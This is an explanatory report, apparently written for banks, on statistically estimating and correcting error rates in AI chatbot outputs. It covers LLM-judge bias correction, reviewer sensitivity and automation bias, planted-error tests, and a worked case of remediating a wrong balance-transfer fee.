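Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) explains that the method uses the human marks to measure the judge's systematic error and remove it. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that the corrected rate is right on average at any sample size.

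Suppose a bank produces 20,000 complaint summaries a month and the judge marks 1,080 of them, or 5.4%, as wrong. Staff review 1,000 at random.

| | Judge: wrong | Judge: right |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer: wrong | 40 | 5 |
| Reviewer: right | 10 | 945 |

H − J is 1 for the five errors the judge missed, −1 for its ten false alarms, and 0 for the rest. Its average is (5 − 10)/1,000, or −0.5%. The corrected error rate is therefore 5.4% − 0.5% = 4.9%, or about 980 summaries.

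Reviewers found errors in 45 of the 1,000 sampled summaries, or 4.5%. The judge marked 5.0% of the sample as wrong, compared with 5.4% of all summaries, so the sample probably contained slightly fewer errors than average. The correction allows for that and reduces the margin of error from 1.3 to 0.8 percentage points. Without the judge, the bank would need about 2,900 reviews for the same precision.

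The same judge would be less useful for the card assistant, which has a 1% error rate. In 1,000 conversations, the judge would miss about one of the ten errors and raise about ten false alarms. The simple correction narrows the margin only if the judge and the reviewers disagree less often than errors occur. Here they would disagree about 11 times for ten errors, so the margin would be slightly wider than without a judge.

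The bank could still benefit from the judge by giving its marks less weight. With a weight just under half, the bank would need about 40% fewer reviews than without the judge. But it has to estimate the best weight from the reviews, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* cautions that this can add considerable uncertainty when there are few reviews.

A biased LLM judge is acceptable if reviewers also mark a small random sample of outputs well, because their marks are enough to show how the judge errs. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives the example of a judge that scores longer texts higher and so underrates a setting that makes writing plainer and shorter.

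The usual margins of error also assume that the bank fixed the sample size in advance. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) develops intervals that remain valid even if reviewers stop once the result is precise enough.

### Combining targeted and random reviews

Reviewers found only 45 errors in the random sample of summaries. With the same 1,000 reviews, the bank could find many more by having them read more of the summaries that the judge marked as wrong. It could still estimate the overall error rate, as long as it knows each summary's chance of selection.

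Suppose reviewers read a random 540 of the 1,080 flagged summaries and 460 of the 18,920 that the judge passed. They find 432 errors among the flagged summaries and two among the others. The bank can correct 434 summaries instead of 45.

To estimate the error rate, each reviewed summary has to be weighted by one divided by its chance of selection, so that it counts for all the summaries it represents. A flagged summary had a one in two chance of selection, so it counts as two. A passed summary had a chance of about one in 41, so it counts as about 41. Dividing 434 by 1,000 without these weights would give an error rate of 43%, which is far too high because flagged summaries are overrepresented in the sample.

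432 × 2 + 2 × 41 = 946 wrong summaries, or 4.7%

The bank can apply the same weights to the judge's mistakes. The 540 flagged reviews contained 108 false alarms, which stand for 216, and the two missed errors stand for 82. Starting from the judge's count:

1,080 − 216 + 82 = 946

The results agree because the bank selected summaries only by the judge's mark. If it also used other information, such as the length of the call, the results could differ slightly. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) extends this combination of weights and predictions to more complicated statistics.

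Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the two errors the judge missed. Finding two in 460 is consistent with anything from about 10 to 295 errors among all the summaries the judge passed. If the bank had read only 46 of those summaries and found one error, that error would have added 411 to the estimate. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) describes the same trade-off for methods that concentrate reviews where a model is uncertain. These methods give more precise estimates than uniform sampling when the uncertainty scores are good, but very noisy estimates when the scores are poor.

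Some targeted reviews fit easily into the calculation because each summary's chance of selection is known. If the bank reads every summary that led to a second complaint, each of those has a selection chance of 1 and counts once, while the random sample covers the rest. A summary that a manager picked on a hunch has no known chance of selection. The bank should correct any error in it but leave it out of the estimate, unless the random sample also drew it.

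### How well current judges perform

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* had eight models judge one another's multiple-choice answers, which gave 56 pairings of a judge with another model. It corrected each judge's results for how often the judge accepted right and wrong answers. Using the judge would have reduced the number of human checks in only six pairings on text questions and in none on questions with images. On the image questions, GPT-5.5 accepted 84% of the right answers but also 40% of the wrong ones.

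A judge's overall accuracy can be misleading. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the right verdict on 84% of GPT-5.5's answers to the text questions, but a judge that accepted every answer would have scored about 81%. Using Claude Sonnet 5 would have required about four times as many human checks as using no judge. The best result came when a strong model, GPT-5.5, judged a much weaker one, Llama 3.1 8B. These tests are only indirect evidence about hallucinations, because a judge with a bank's fee table to check against has an easier task than one answering exam questions.

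In a small test closer to banking, Wang had GPT-5.4-mini re-mark 120 of Qwen's answers to check the marking program. It agreed with the program on 90% of the answers marked right and 93% of those marked wrong. At those rates, a model checking the card assistant's 40,000 conversations, 400 of them wrong, would catch about 370 errors and raise almost 4,000 false alarms, so more than nine in ten of its flags would be mistaken. A real judge might do better, since many of the disagreements were about ambiguous conventions and the program itself was sometimes wrong.

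The examples in a judge's instructions can also make it too lenient. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) varied the share of accepted answers among these examples in tests on questions about videos. When most of the examples were accepted answers, the judge became much more lenient, and on one set the measured accuracy rose by 26.8 percentage points although the answers had not changed. Using mostly rejected answers did not make the judge too strict. Using equal numbers of accepted and rejected answers removed the inflation but did not make the judge reliable on individual answers. A bank that took its examples from past reviews could easily make its judge too lenient, because nearly all of those examples would be correct.

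### When the judge and the system make the same mistake

The main argument for replacing human reviewers with language-model judges is that the models can read every output and don't get tired. In the summarising experiment described earlier, a language model also agreed more closely with an expert auditor than the human annotators did. *Effective Generative AI Model Risk Management* (Breeden, 2025) proposes that a language model check sampled messages and send only the questionable ones to staff. Breeden heads Deep Future Analytics, a company that works on this kind of risk.

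Breeden accepts that a judge may share the system's biases, but blames this on vague questions such as whether a message is ethical. He proposes that people write specific statements that must be true of an acceptable message, and that the judge compare facts with the bank's records. This should work well for fees, because the judge no longer has to rely on what it learned in training. It helps less if the judge and the chatbot both misidentify the account a customer is asking about, because the judge would then check the answer against the wrong fee.

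Different models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. The researchers then used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the one used as the key, especially those from the same company, because errors they shared with it counted as correct.

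Better models don't solve the problem. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend, and question difficulty explained little of it.

A second judge may therefore add less than a bank expects. Suppose the card assistant makes 400 errors and each of two judges misses 20% of them. If the judges' mistakes were unrelated, only 16 errors would get past both. If the second judge also missed three-quarters of the 80 errors the first missed, 60 would get past both. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with Jev, the system from the complaint-rewriting test that returns probabilities instead of text. Jev and the language models made mistakes in the same places even though they work differently, and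 combining them brought only small gains.

Under Breeden's proposal, nobody would see the errors that both the chatbot and the judge treated as correct. A bank can use a judge to decide where reviewers spend most of their time, but they also need to read a random sample of the outputs the judge passed. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each combination of model and judge against known answers, so the bank should repeat the check whenever a supplier replaces either one.

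## How many errors reviewers miss

The sample sizes calculated so far assume that reviewers catch every error in the outputs they read. In experiments with known errors, people caught between a quarter and four-fifths of them. A bank needs to estimate its own reviewers' sensitivity, the share of errors they catch, before it can say how often its chatbot is wrong.

### Three experiments with known errors

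No published experiment appears to have had bank staff check AI-written text for known errors. Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes the closest work in banking, a field experiment on people working with an algorithm's loan recommendations. Experiments in other settings give a rough idea of what to expect.

Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, gave 813 managers 20 minutes to review five documents containing deliberate errors. Finance managers reviewed budgets, and human resources managers reviewed job descriptions. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 online workers check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables in company reports. In a simulation summarised in epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), Biro and colleagues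 asked 20 primary care doctors to edit AI-drafted replies to patients.

| Study | Reviewers | Items with errors | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiles and colleagues | 813 managers | All five documents | 41% |
| Beck and colleagues | 2,784 online workers | Four of the seven scored figures | 31% to 82%, depending on the type of error |
| Biro and colleagues | 20 doctors | Four of 18 replies | 25% to 35%, depending on the error |

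The 41% is the average for managers who believed that an AI tool had written the documents, excluding the one in eight who submitted nothing. About 30% of the passages these managers flagged were not errors. They could also request a second reviewer, and they gained from doing so if they had caught fewer than half the errors but lost if they had caught more. Only 58% made the right choice, so a bank can't rely on reviewers to know when they have missed a lot. The paper is a preliminary draft and doesn't give the number of errors in each document.

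The online workers caught 82% of figures with wrong digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong cell, such as another year's total. They caught only 31% of errors that required them to apply a definition, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen. On one difficult table, 79% of them rejected a correct figure. They spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three figures and 48 seconds on each later one. They could see the source table on the same screen, so lack of access to it cannot explain the errors they missed.

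Of the 20 doctors, 13 to 15 missed each of the four errors in the medical drafts. The doctors sent between 35% and 45% of the drafts with errors without editing them, and Medical Economics reports that all but one of the doctors sent at least one message with an error. Even so, 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe. With so few doctors and errors, the percentages are approximate.

### Why reviewers overlook errors

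American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* reports that the information company Wolters Kluwer asked 230 US bank professionals which human factor posed the greatest risk to their AI safety. The most common answer, chosen by 34%, was automation bias, or trusting the machine too readily.

*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on medical reasoning, describes a test by Dratsch and colleagues in which the bias was very strong. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave correct ratings 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 46% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the share fell from 80% to 20%.

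In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts in pathology did better. They estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. They abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%. That total includes cases where the AI was right, so the rate among wrong suggestions was higher. Forming their own opinion first may have protected the experts. A bank could copy this by having reviewers look up the fee before they read the chatbot's answer.

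Reviewers' expertise and stake in the task may also affect how many errors they miss. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who knew little about the task and had no stake in it. When experts did work like their own, the evidence of bias was much weaker or absent. Bank staff might therefore miss fewer errors than the online workers who checked emissions figures, although Biro's doctors missed most of the errors despite being experts on a familiar task.

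Polished writing makes flaws harder to notice. The software company Atlassian gave 903 reviewers a draft proposal for a self-help website. The proposal had two serious flaws, including the lack of a plan for getting employees to use the site. Reviewers were less likely to spot the flaws when AI had polished the text. *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026) recorded the brain activity of 27 people as they read AI-written text. Their brains responded differently to invented and accurate words only when they recognised the error. This suggests that people who miss an error often feel no doubt about it, so telling reviewers to report every doubt may not help much.

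Fatigue is another plausible cause, but there is little direct evidence from text review. The emissions task took about nine minutes, too short to show how well people check after four hours. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for visual targets and attributed most missed rare targets to mind wandering (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*). Mind wandering is different from fatigue, but it could also affect a reviewer who reads correct answers all day.

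The tendency to miss rare targets is well established in visual search. Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did (cited in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*). Trained radiologists and airport baggage screeners also show this tendency. People sometimes get into the habit of answering that nothing is there, and answer too soon, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

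No experiment appears to have tested whether the same happens when people check text, but there are reasons to expect it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a screening image stays in view until the examiner moves on, unlike the brief signals in older studies of vigilance. A chatbot's answer also stays on the screen until the reviewer decides to stop checking. After marking hundreds of claims as supported, the reviewer may mark the next one as supported out of habit.

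The main difference from screening is that a wrong fee looks just like a right one until the reviewer opens the fee table, whereas a screener who looks straight at a weapon has a good chance of recognising it. A reviewer who looks up every fee should catch the wrong ones however rare they are, but may stop looking them up after weeks of finding them correct. A bank can watch for this by logging whether reviewers open the source.

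Errors were much more common in the emissions and medical experiments than in the card-servicing example, where only 1% of conversations are wrong. If people reviewing text are more likely to miss errors when errors are rare, the bank's reviewers could miss an even larger share than the people in those experiments did.

### The effect on sample size

If a share p of conversations are wrong and reviewers catch a share s of the errors, each random review reveals an error with probability s × p. This replaces p in the earlier formula for a 95% chance of finding at least one error:

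n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − s × p)

The table applies this to an error rate of 1%. The last two rows use the managers' average of 41% and the middle of the doctors' range.

| Reviewer sensitivity | Chance that 299 reviews reveal an error | Reviews needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 299 |
| 70% | 88% | 427 |
| 41% | 71% | 730 |
| 30% | 59% | 998 |

If reviewers catch 70% of errors (a sensitivity, s, of 0.7), the bank needs 128 extra reviews a month, which take about 13 hours at six minutes each. Finding no errors in a sample is also weaker evidence, because the rule of three's upper limit on the error rate rises from 3/n to 3/(s × n), where n is the number of reviews. If reviewers find no errors in 300 reviews, the bank can rule out only error rates above about 1.4%, instead of 1%.

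### Correcting the observed error rate

The outputs that reviewers mark as wrong are a mixture of real errors and false alarms. Let f be the false alarm rate, the share of correct outputs that reviewers mark as wrong. The observed error rate q is then:

q = s × p + f × (1 − p)

The first term is the errors that reviewers catch, and the second is the correct outputs that they misjudge. Solving for the true error rate gives:

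p = (q − f) / (s − f)

In the earlier example of complaint summaries, reviewers marked 45 of 1,000 as wrong, an observed rate of 4.5%. Suppose their sensitivity is 70% and their false alarm rate is 1%:

p = (0.045 − 0.01) / (0.70 − 0.01) = 5.1%

About 51 of the 1,000 summaries were therefore wrong. Reviewers caught about 36 of them and raised about nine false alarms. The correction also widens the margin of error from 1.3 to about 1.9 percentage points, even if the bank knows s and f exactly.

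A small change in the false alarm rate greatly changes the corrected error rate. If the false alarm rate were 2%, the corrected error rate would be 3.7%, which is below the observed rate. For the card assistant, with only 1% of conversations wrong, a false alarm rate of 1% would mean that more than half the conversations marked as wrong were right. The bank should therefore have an expert confirm every marked error, which takes little work because there are so few. If this removes the false alarms, the bank only has to divide the confirmed error rate by the sensitivity to get the corrected rate.

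### How to measure sensitivity

A bank can measure reviewers' sensitivity, the share of errors they catch, most directly by planting errors. It copies some real outputs, changes a fact in each copy and mixes the copies in with the outputs under review. Customers never see the altered copies, and the bank excludes them from the error rate. Leigh Coney, a consultant, recommends planting errors in AI outputs and sharing the results anonymously with the whole team, according to American Banker.

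Suppose reviewers catch 35 of 50 planted errors. The estimated sensitivity is 70%, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from 56% to 81%. If sensitivity were 56%, the corrected error rate for the complaint summaries would be 6.3%, and the card assistant would need about 530 reviews a month. At 81%, those figures would be 4.4% and about 370. Narrowing the margin to five percentage points either way would take about 320 planted errors.

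Planting many errors at once could distort the result. If the bank added 50 conversations with planted errors to one month's 299 card conversations, the share with errors would rise from 1% to about 15%, and reviewers might become more alert than usual. Adding five a month would keep the share below 3%, but the bank would need ten months to reach 50.

Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) reports that, in one test, automated checkers caught 71% to 98% of false percentages but only 49% to 86% of false dollar amounts. The planted percentages were often obviously wrong, while a dollar amount that is 12.8% too high can look plausible for a large company. Human reviewers also find some types of error much harder to catch than others. At the rates in the emissions experiment, they would catch about 36 of 50 planted errors (72%) if 40 were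 wrong digits and ten could be caught only by applying a rule. If the chatbot's real errors were split equally between the two types, they would catch only about 57%.

When the bank plants errors to test its reviewers, it should model them on real ones, as Beck and colleagues did with mistakes that language models had made on similar tables. The bank can use its own error log, but the log contains only errors that someone has noticed. If the bank plants only those, it will overestimate the share of errors its reviewers catch.

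A blind second review, in which two people check the same outputs separately, uses real errors. In the earlier example, each reviewer marked 14 of 200 claims as wrong, and eight of those were the same. If all the marks were correct, the first reviewer caught eight of the 14 errors that the second found, a sensitivity of 57%. If the first reviewer's 14 errors are therefore 57% of the total, there are 14 / 0.57, or about 25, errors in all, of which the two reviewers found 20 between them. This total is probably too low, and the sensitivity too high, because both reviewers are likely to catch the obvious errors and miss the same difficult ones.

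The bank can also have an expert recheck outputs that reviewers passed, much as mortgage lenders recheck files that an outside firm has reviewed. Suppose reviewers find errors in 35 of 1,000 complaint summaries and pass the other 965. An expert rereads a random 200 of the passed summaries and finds errors in three, which suggests that about 14 of the 965 have errors. Sensitivity is then 35 / (35 + 14), or about 71%, but because this estimate is based on only three missed errors, the true figure could be anywhere from 46% to 88%.

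Having an expert reread conversations that reviewers passed is an impractical way to measure sensitivity (the share of errors reviewers catch) when errors are very rare. If 1% of card conversations are wrong and reviewers catch 70% of them, the expert would have to reread about 3,300 passed conversations to find ten missed errors. Even a few missed errors are useful, though, because the bank can use them to decide what kinds of errors to plant when it tests reviewers.

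### How well the remedies work

Reviewers need links to sources, but showing people more information doesn't always help them find errors. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA, 2025) tested whether consumers could spot errors in credit decisions made with an algorithm's help. Listing the data behind a decision made it harder for them to spot wrong data but easier to challenge faulty logic, according to AFIA's *FCA releases Research Note on the role of AI in credit decisions*. Bank reviewers have more training than these consumers, so a bank should test its own review screens.

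Claim-by-claim checklists should stop reviewers from skipping claims, but no one seems to have measured their effect on staff who check AI text. Requiring reviewers to correct the errors they find may lead them to miss more. In the emissions experiment, workers who had to enter the correct value after rejecting a figure rejected fewer figures and let more errors through. They also raised fewer false alarms, so their overall accuracy didn't suffer. A bank that wants to catch more errors could let reviewers mark an error with a single click and have someone else fill in the details. It could also require reviewers to record the source for each claim they pass, so that passing a claim is no longer easier than rejecting it.

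Shorter sessions are sensible because attention wanders, but no measurements support a particular length. A bank could test for a decline by planting errors early and late in the day and comparing how many reviewers catch. Paying reviewers for accuracy may achieve little. Offering online workers a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate 10% made no meaningful difference, although a larger bonus might have.

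Two people who review separately and each catch 70% of errors would together catch 91% if their misses were unrelated, but fewer if they overlooked the same errors, as two automated judges might. But in visual search, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for missed rare targets, including slower responses and pairs of people searching together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and that they also caused more false alarms. Those pairs worked together, though, and people who review separately may do better.

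A second reading is a poor use of time if the bank only wants to detect a problem. With 598 readings, it could have 299 card conversations read twice, by different people, or 598 different conversations read once each. At a 1% error rate, reading 299 conversations twice, independently, would find at least one error about 93% of the time. Reading 598 once would do so more than 98% of the time. Second readers are more valuable for approval before release, where an error the first reader misses would otherwise reach a customer.

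Planted errors may not make reviewers more alert. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known targets did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. Banks would do better to use planted errors mainly to measure sensitivity, and to run short practice sessions with feedback separately.

Labels are easier to change. In Atlassian's experiment, marking the polished proposal "Early Draft" almost eliminated the harm from the polish, though reviewers might stop noticing a label they see every day. Wiles and colleagues found that calling the AI an employee instead of a tool made no difference on average. But among managers whose companies already listed AI agents on their organisation charts, it lowered the share of errors caught from 37% to about 30% and led managers to hold themselves less responsible for the documents. A bank loses nothing by calling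 its drafting AI a tool and naming a person responsible for each output.

### When checking costs more than the AI saves

Careful review can take longer than the work it replaces. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors. Editing an AI draft could take a doctor longer than writing the reply from scratch, according to a summary by C4TBH. Patrick Hall of George Washington University gave American Banker a hypothetical example in which an AI prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person then spends 11 hours verifying them.

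This is a strong objection to approving every output but a weak one to sampling. Reviewing 427 card conversations a month takes about 43 hours. If the assistant saves staff one minute in each of its 40,000 conversations, it saves 667 hours.

When a person must approve each letter, the bank has to include checking time in its calculation of what the AI saves. If an employee needs 12 minutes to write a letter and nine to check an AI draft properly, the tool saves three minutes. An employee who spends only three minutes checking appears to save nine, but may be sending out errors that a proper check would have caught. Celent analyst Alenka Grealish recommends in American Banker that pilots include control groups to find out whether such tools save time. The bank could have half its staff write letters without the tool, then compare the two groups' total time and the errors in their finished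 letters.

Letters written by employees may need checking as well. In the experiment with managers, those who believed an employee had written the documents caught about the same share of errors as those who believed an AI tool had. If a bank already has a second person check its letters, only the extra checking time is a disadvantage of using AI.

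## Recording and correcting a wrong fee quoted to customers

Most of the work comes after a reviewer catches an error. Suppose the bank with the card-servicing assistant raised its balance transfer fee from 3% to 5% on 1 September. On 14 September, a customer asked what it would cost to move $4,000 from another bank's card, and the assistant replied that the fee was 3%, or $120. The conversation was in September's random sample of 299, and a reviewer read it on 5 October.

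### The log entry

The reviewer compares the answer with the current card terms, finds the contradiction and fills in the log.

| Field | Entry | What the bank can find out from it later |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | No. 31877, 14 September | Which customer to contact, and what had changed by that date |
| Prompt | The question about moving $4,000, in full | How customers word this question |
| Output | The answer of 3%, or $120, in full | What the bank told the customer |
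| Retrieved source | Card terms, version 7, section 6 | Which other answers relied on the same text |
| Model and prompt version | Model 4.2, prompt 12 | Whether the error began with an update |
| Risk tier | 2: High | How quickly staff had to respond |
| Selection | Random, 299 of 40,000 | Whether the error counts towards the error rate |
| Reviewer | R3, 5 October; R7 confirmed | Who read it, and how long the error went unnoticed |
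| Codes | Contradicted; cause: outdated document | How often this type of error occurs |
| Severity | High | Whether one case was enough to act on |
| Evidence | Version 8, section 6: 5% from 1 September. Account record: transfer on 15 September, $200 fee | Whether someone else would reach the same judgement |
| Decision | Refund $80; send transfer questions to staff; search past conversations | Who decided what, and whether it was enough |
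| Closure | Open; repair due 12 October | Whether the repair is overdue |

The retrieved source is the most useful field here because it shows that the assistant accurately quoted an expired document. The model version can be harder to record if a supplier runs the model. National Law Review notes that vendors may add AI functions to a product without the bank realizing how the risk has changed, and that banks may want contracts to require advance notice of material changes.

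Reviewers should also log the conversations they pass, with the same details of source, version and selection. The bank needs these records to calculate an error rate and to have an expert recheck what reviewers passed. In this case, the bank searches the log for version 7 of the terms and finds another sampled conversation, from 22 September, in which a reviewer passed an answer quoting the 3% fee. If the log contained only errors, the bank would not know that a reviewer had read that answer and missed the mistake.

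### Acting before the investigation ends

The assistant quotes the wrong fee to about eight customers a day, so a week's delay would misinform about 56 more. The bank should stop the assistant from answering questions about balance transfers the day the reviewer finds the error, and send those questions to staff. The bank can do this before a colleague confirms the error, because if the reviewer is wrong, a few customers will have waited longer for an answer.

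Technical monitoring would not have detected the wrong fee. PYMNTS's *OCC Brings Agentic AI Into Bank Examinations* reports a warning from Alexander Boyd, a lawyer at Polsinelli, that an AI agent could send customers inaccurate information without triggering the usual alerts for an intrusion or outage. Boyd's firm recommends rehearsing such cases, which can show whether staff have the access and authority to contain the system while keeping the banking service running. The card bank could usefully rehearse a case in which a reviewer finds a wrong fee at five o'clock on a Friday and has to reach someone who can stop the system from answering questions on that topic.

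The bank needs another rule for the error rate, because frequent small errors also deserve attention. It should write down both rules before the reviews begin.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| One high-severity error | Restrict the topic the same day, correct the customer's case and search for others |
| A high-severity error that could affect any topic, such as reading the wrong customer's account | Stop the assistant until the bank knows the cause |
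| Nine or more errors of any severity in the month's 299 reviews | Investigate the causes within a week, and restrict any topic where errors are concentrated |

The figure of nine comes from the control chart in the worked example. September's reviewers marked only three conversations as wrong, including this one, so the chart would not have prompted anyone to act. A larger sample would not have made the case for action much stronger, because the expired document already shows why the assistant quoted the wrong fee and that it could do so again.

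Shutting down the whole assistant would be excessive here, since customers can still get correct answers about payment dates or lost cards. A complete shutdown makes sense when the bank cannot tell which answers are affected. Someone who does not run the assistant should approve its return to service, for the same reason that the system's owner should not be its only reviewer.

### Isolated or systematic

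To find out whether the error will recur, staff can repeatedly ask the same question of a test copy of the assistant that has the same model, prompt and documents. If it quotes the wrong 3% fee in 18 of 20 attempts, the error is systematic. If it gives the right fee all 20 times, the bank still can't dismiss the error as isolated, because that result is consistent with an error rate of up to 14% (at 95% confidence).

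An expired document in the store also suggests there may be others. Comparing every fee document in the store with the current terms would be a quicker and more thorough way to look for them than reviewing more conversations. A larger sample of conversations is more useful for finding errors that this comparison would miss, such as fees that the assistant looked up correctly but applied to the wrong card. If staff read another 150 random conversations about fees and find no errors, they can rule out an error rate above about 2% for that subject. The bank should leave this sample out of the overall error rate.

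### The OCC's approach to wrong fees

The OCC's November framework treats wrong fees as a compliance risk. According to Legal 500, this applies to AI used in customer service, marketing, servicing, collections and disclosures. Such errors may expose a bank to claims under US law against unfair, deceptive or abusive acts or practices (UDAAP).

The OCC (2026) groups its topics under six pillars. One of them, resilience, concerns a bank's ability to detect, contain, recover from and remediate failures. Legal 500 reports that after what the OCC calls a "misfire", banks may identify everyone affected, assess the harm to each and independently verify that remediation is complete.

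None of this is mandatory, but a bank that refunds only the customer in the sample could still face claims from other customers who were quoted the wrong fee. Steptoe advises banks to consider whether they can identify affected customers, reconstruct errors and correct them.

### Finding every affected customer

In September, the assistant quoted the wrong transfer fee in 240 conversations. The random sample contained two of them, so it cannot replace a list of affected customers.

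The bank has to search all the conversations since 1 September. If staff search for "balance transfer" and "3%", they will miss customers who asked about moving a debt and answers that gave the fee only in dollars. They will also miss most conversations in Spanish. Searching for every answer that relied on section 6 of version 7 avoids these problems, provided the system recorded its sources for all conversations, not only the sampled ones.

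Suppose this search finds 310 conversations up to 5 October. Staff read them and find that the 3% fee was correct in 30 conversations, because those customers had a promotional offer. The fee was wrong in the other 280, which involve 265 customers because some asked more than once.

The assistant might also have quoted 3% without looking up the old terms, such as by repeating a figure the customer had mentioned. Suppose another 900 conversations mention moving a balance or a debt. If staff read a random 200 of these and found no errors, up to about a dozen of the 900 could still be wrong. That would be good enough for estimating the error rate, but those customers would get no correction. The bank should therefore read all 900 just for the transfer fee, which would take about 15 hours at a minute each. Suppose it finds no more errors.

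### Individual harm and completion

Account records show that 110 of the 265 customers made a transfer after getting the wrong answer and paid 5%. The customer with $4,000 paid $200 instead of the $120 the assistant had quoted. The simplest remedy is to refund the difference, plus any interest the customer paid on it. A refund also protects a customer who turned down another bank's 4% offer because 3% seemed cheaper.

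Refunding the extra 2% to all 110 customers makes more financial sense than asking each to prove that the wrong answer influenced them. If the average transfer was $3,500, the refunds would cost $7,700 before interest. Investigating why each customer made the transfer could easily cost more, and some customers would not reply.

The other 155 customers made no transfer and probably lost nothing, but some may still be planning one. The bank should write to them with the correct fee. If the assistant had overstated the fee, these customers would be the most likely to have been harmed, because some would have given up a transfer that would have saved them interest. Their account records would show no charge to refund, so the bank would have to contact them to find out who had been harmed.

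Staff should handle these corrections. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026), a law firm's briefing, suggests that a contract might let an AI customer service agent answer account questions but forbid it to waive fees, issue refunds or accept liability. The assistant is also poorly placed to explain the refund because it misquoted the fee.

Someone outside the team that made the corrections should then check the list of 110 customers against their accounts, because a count of letters or refund instructions would miss failed payments. If six refunds failed because the customers had closed their accounts, the team could truthfully report that it had "issued 110 refunds" while six people were still waiting for their money. The case should stay open until the bank has paid them another way or recorded its attempts to reach them.

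### Testing the repair

To repair the error, the bank first removes version 7 from the document store. Staff should then repeat the original question, but a correct answer is not enough, because a developer could fix the answer to that wording and leave others wrong. They can then ask 59 new questions about transfers, the same number that the bank reviews right after a major change. These questions should vary in wording, amount and language.

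The tests should also include customers with the promotional offer. A repair that made the assistant always say 5% would pass every other test but misinform customers entitled to 3%. Once the assistant resumes answering transfer questions, reviewers can read every such answer for a week, at about nine a day.

Even after the bank removes the outdated document, the assistant could quote a wrong fee when another document expires. According to Mayer Brown, the OCC suggests stating a system's limits in terms a bank can test. One such limit for the card assistant would be to quote fees only from documents in force on the day of the conversation. Software can check this for every answer by comparing two dates, so the bank would not have to wait for a reviewer to find the next outdated fee.

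### How long to keep conversations

The look-back depends on records that the bank might prefer to delete. If the bank erased conversations after 30 days, it would have deleted those from 1 to 4 September, including about 32 that contained the wrong fee, before the reviewer found the error. It could still refund everyone who made a transfer during those days, including people who had never asked the assistant, but it could not identify those who still believed the old fee applied.

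Keeping every record indefinitely would also create privacy risks. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* reports the OCC's concern that AI tools may retain or reproduce sensitive customer information, or infer things that customers never disclosed. A customer discussing a late payment might mention an illness or a divorce. Morrison Foerster says the framework's privacy considerations include access, retention, deletion and limits on the data a bank collects. The firm adds that data governance may cover new data in prompts, outputs and logs.

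A bank can reduce the conflict by keeping different records for different periods, within legal limits. It might delete the text of most conversations after six months but keep the account number, date, software versions and retrieved sources for longer. It could then still identify everyone whose answer relied on version 7, but it couldn't tell exactly what the assistant told them. When reviewers find a severe error, the bank should keep all conversations that might be affected until the case is closed.

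The bank should limit what goes into the review log and who can link it to a customer, because the log copies text from customers' conversations. Reviewers can record the question about the transfer and leave out the customer's reasons for being in debt. Most people who use the log need only the conversation number, so the bank can restrict access to the file that links that number to the customer's name.

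### The monthly report to managers

Morrison Foerster's summary of the OCC's framework lists incidents, customer remediation, control exceptions and significant changes among the subjects internal reports may cover. The card assistant's September report could fit in a short table.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Error rate in the random sample | 3 of 299 conversations, or 1.0% (95% interval 0.2% to 2.9%) |
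| Reviewer sensitivity | 35 of 50 planted errors, or 70% (95% interval 56% to 81%) |
| Error rate corrected for sensitivity | 1.4% |
| Severe findings | One: wrong balance transfer fee, 265 customers |
| Customer remediation | 104 of 110 refunds complete; 155 letters of correction sent |
| Overdue repairs | One: answers omit a condition for waiving the annual fee, 12 days late |

The 280 wrong answers from the look-back should not count towards the sample's error rate, because staff went looking for them. But they do give managers a minimum for September. At least 240 of that month's 40,000 conversations, or 0.6%, were wrong, so managers can rule out any rate below 0.6% in the sample's interval.

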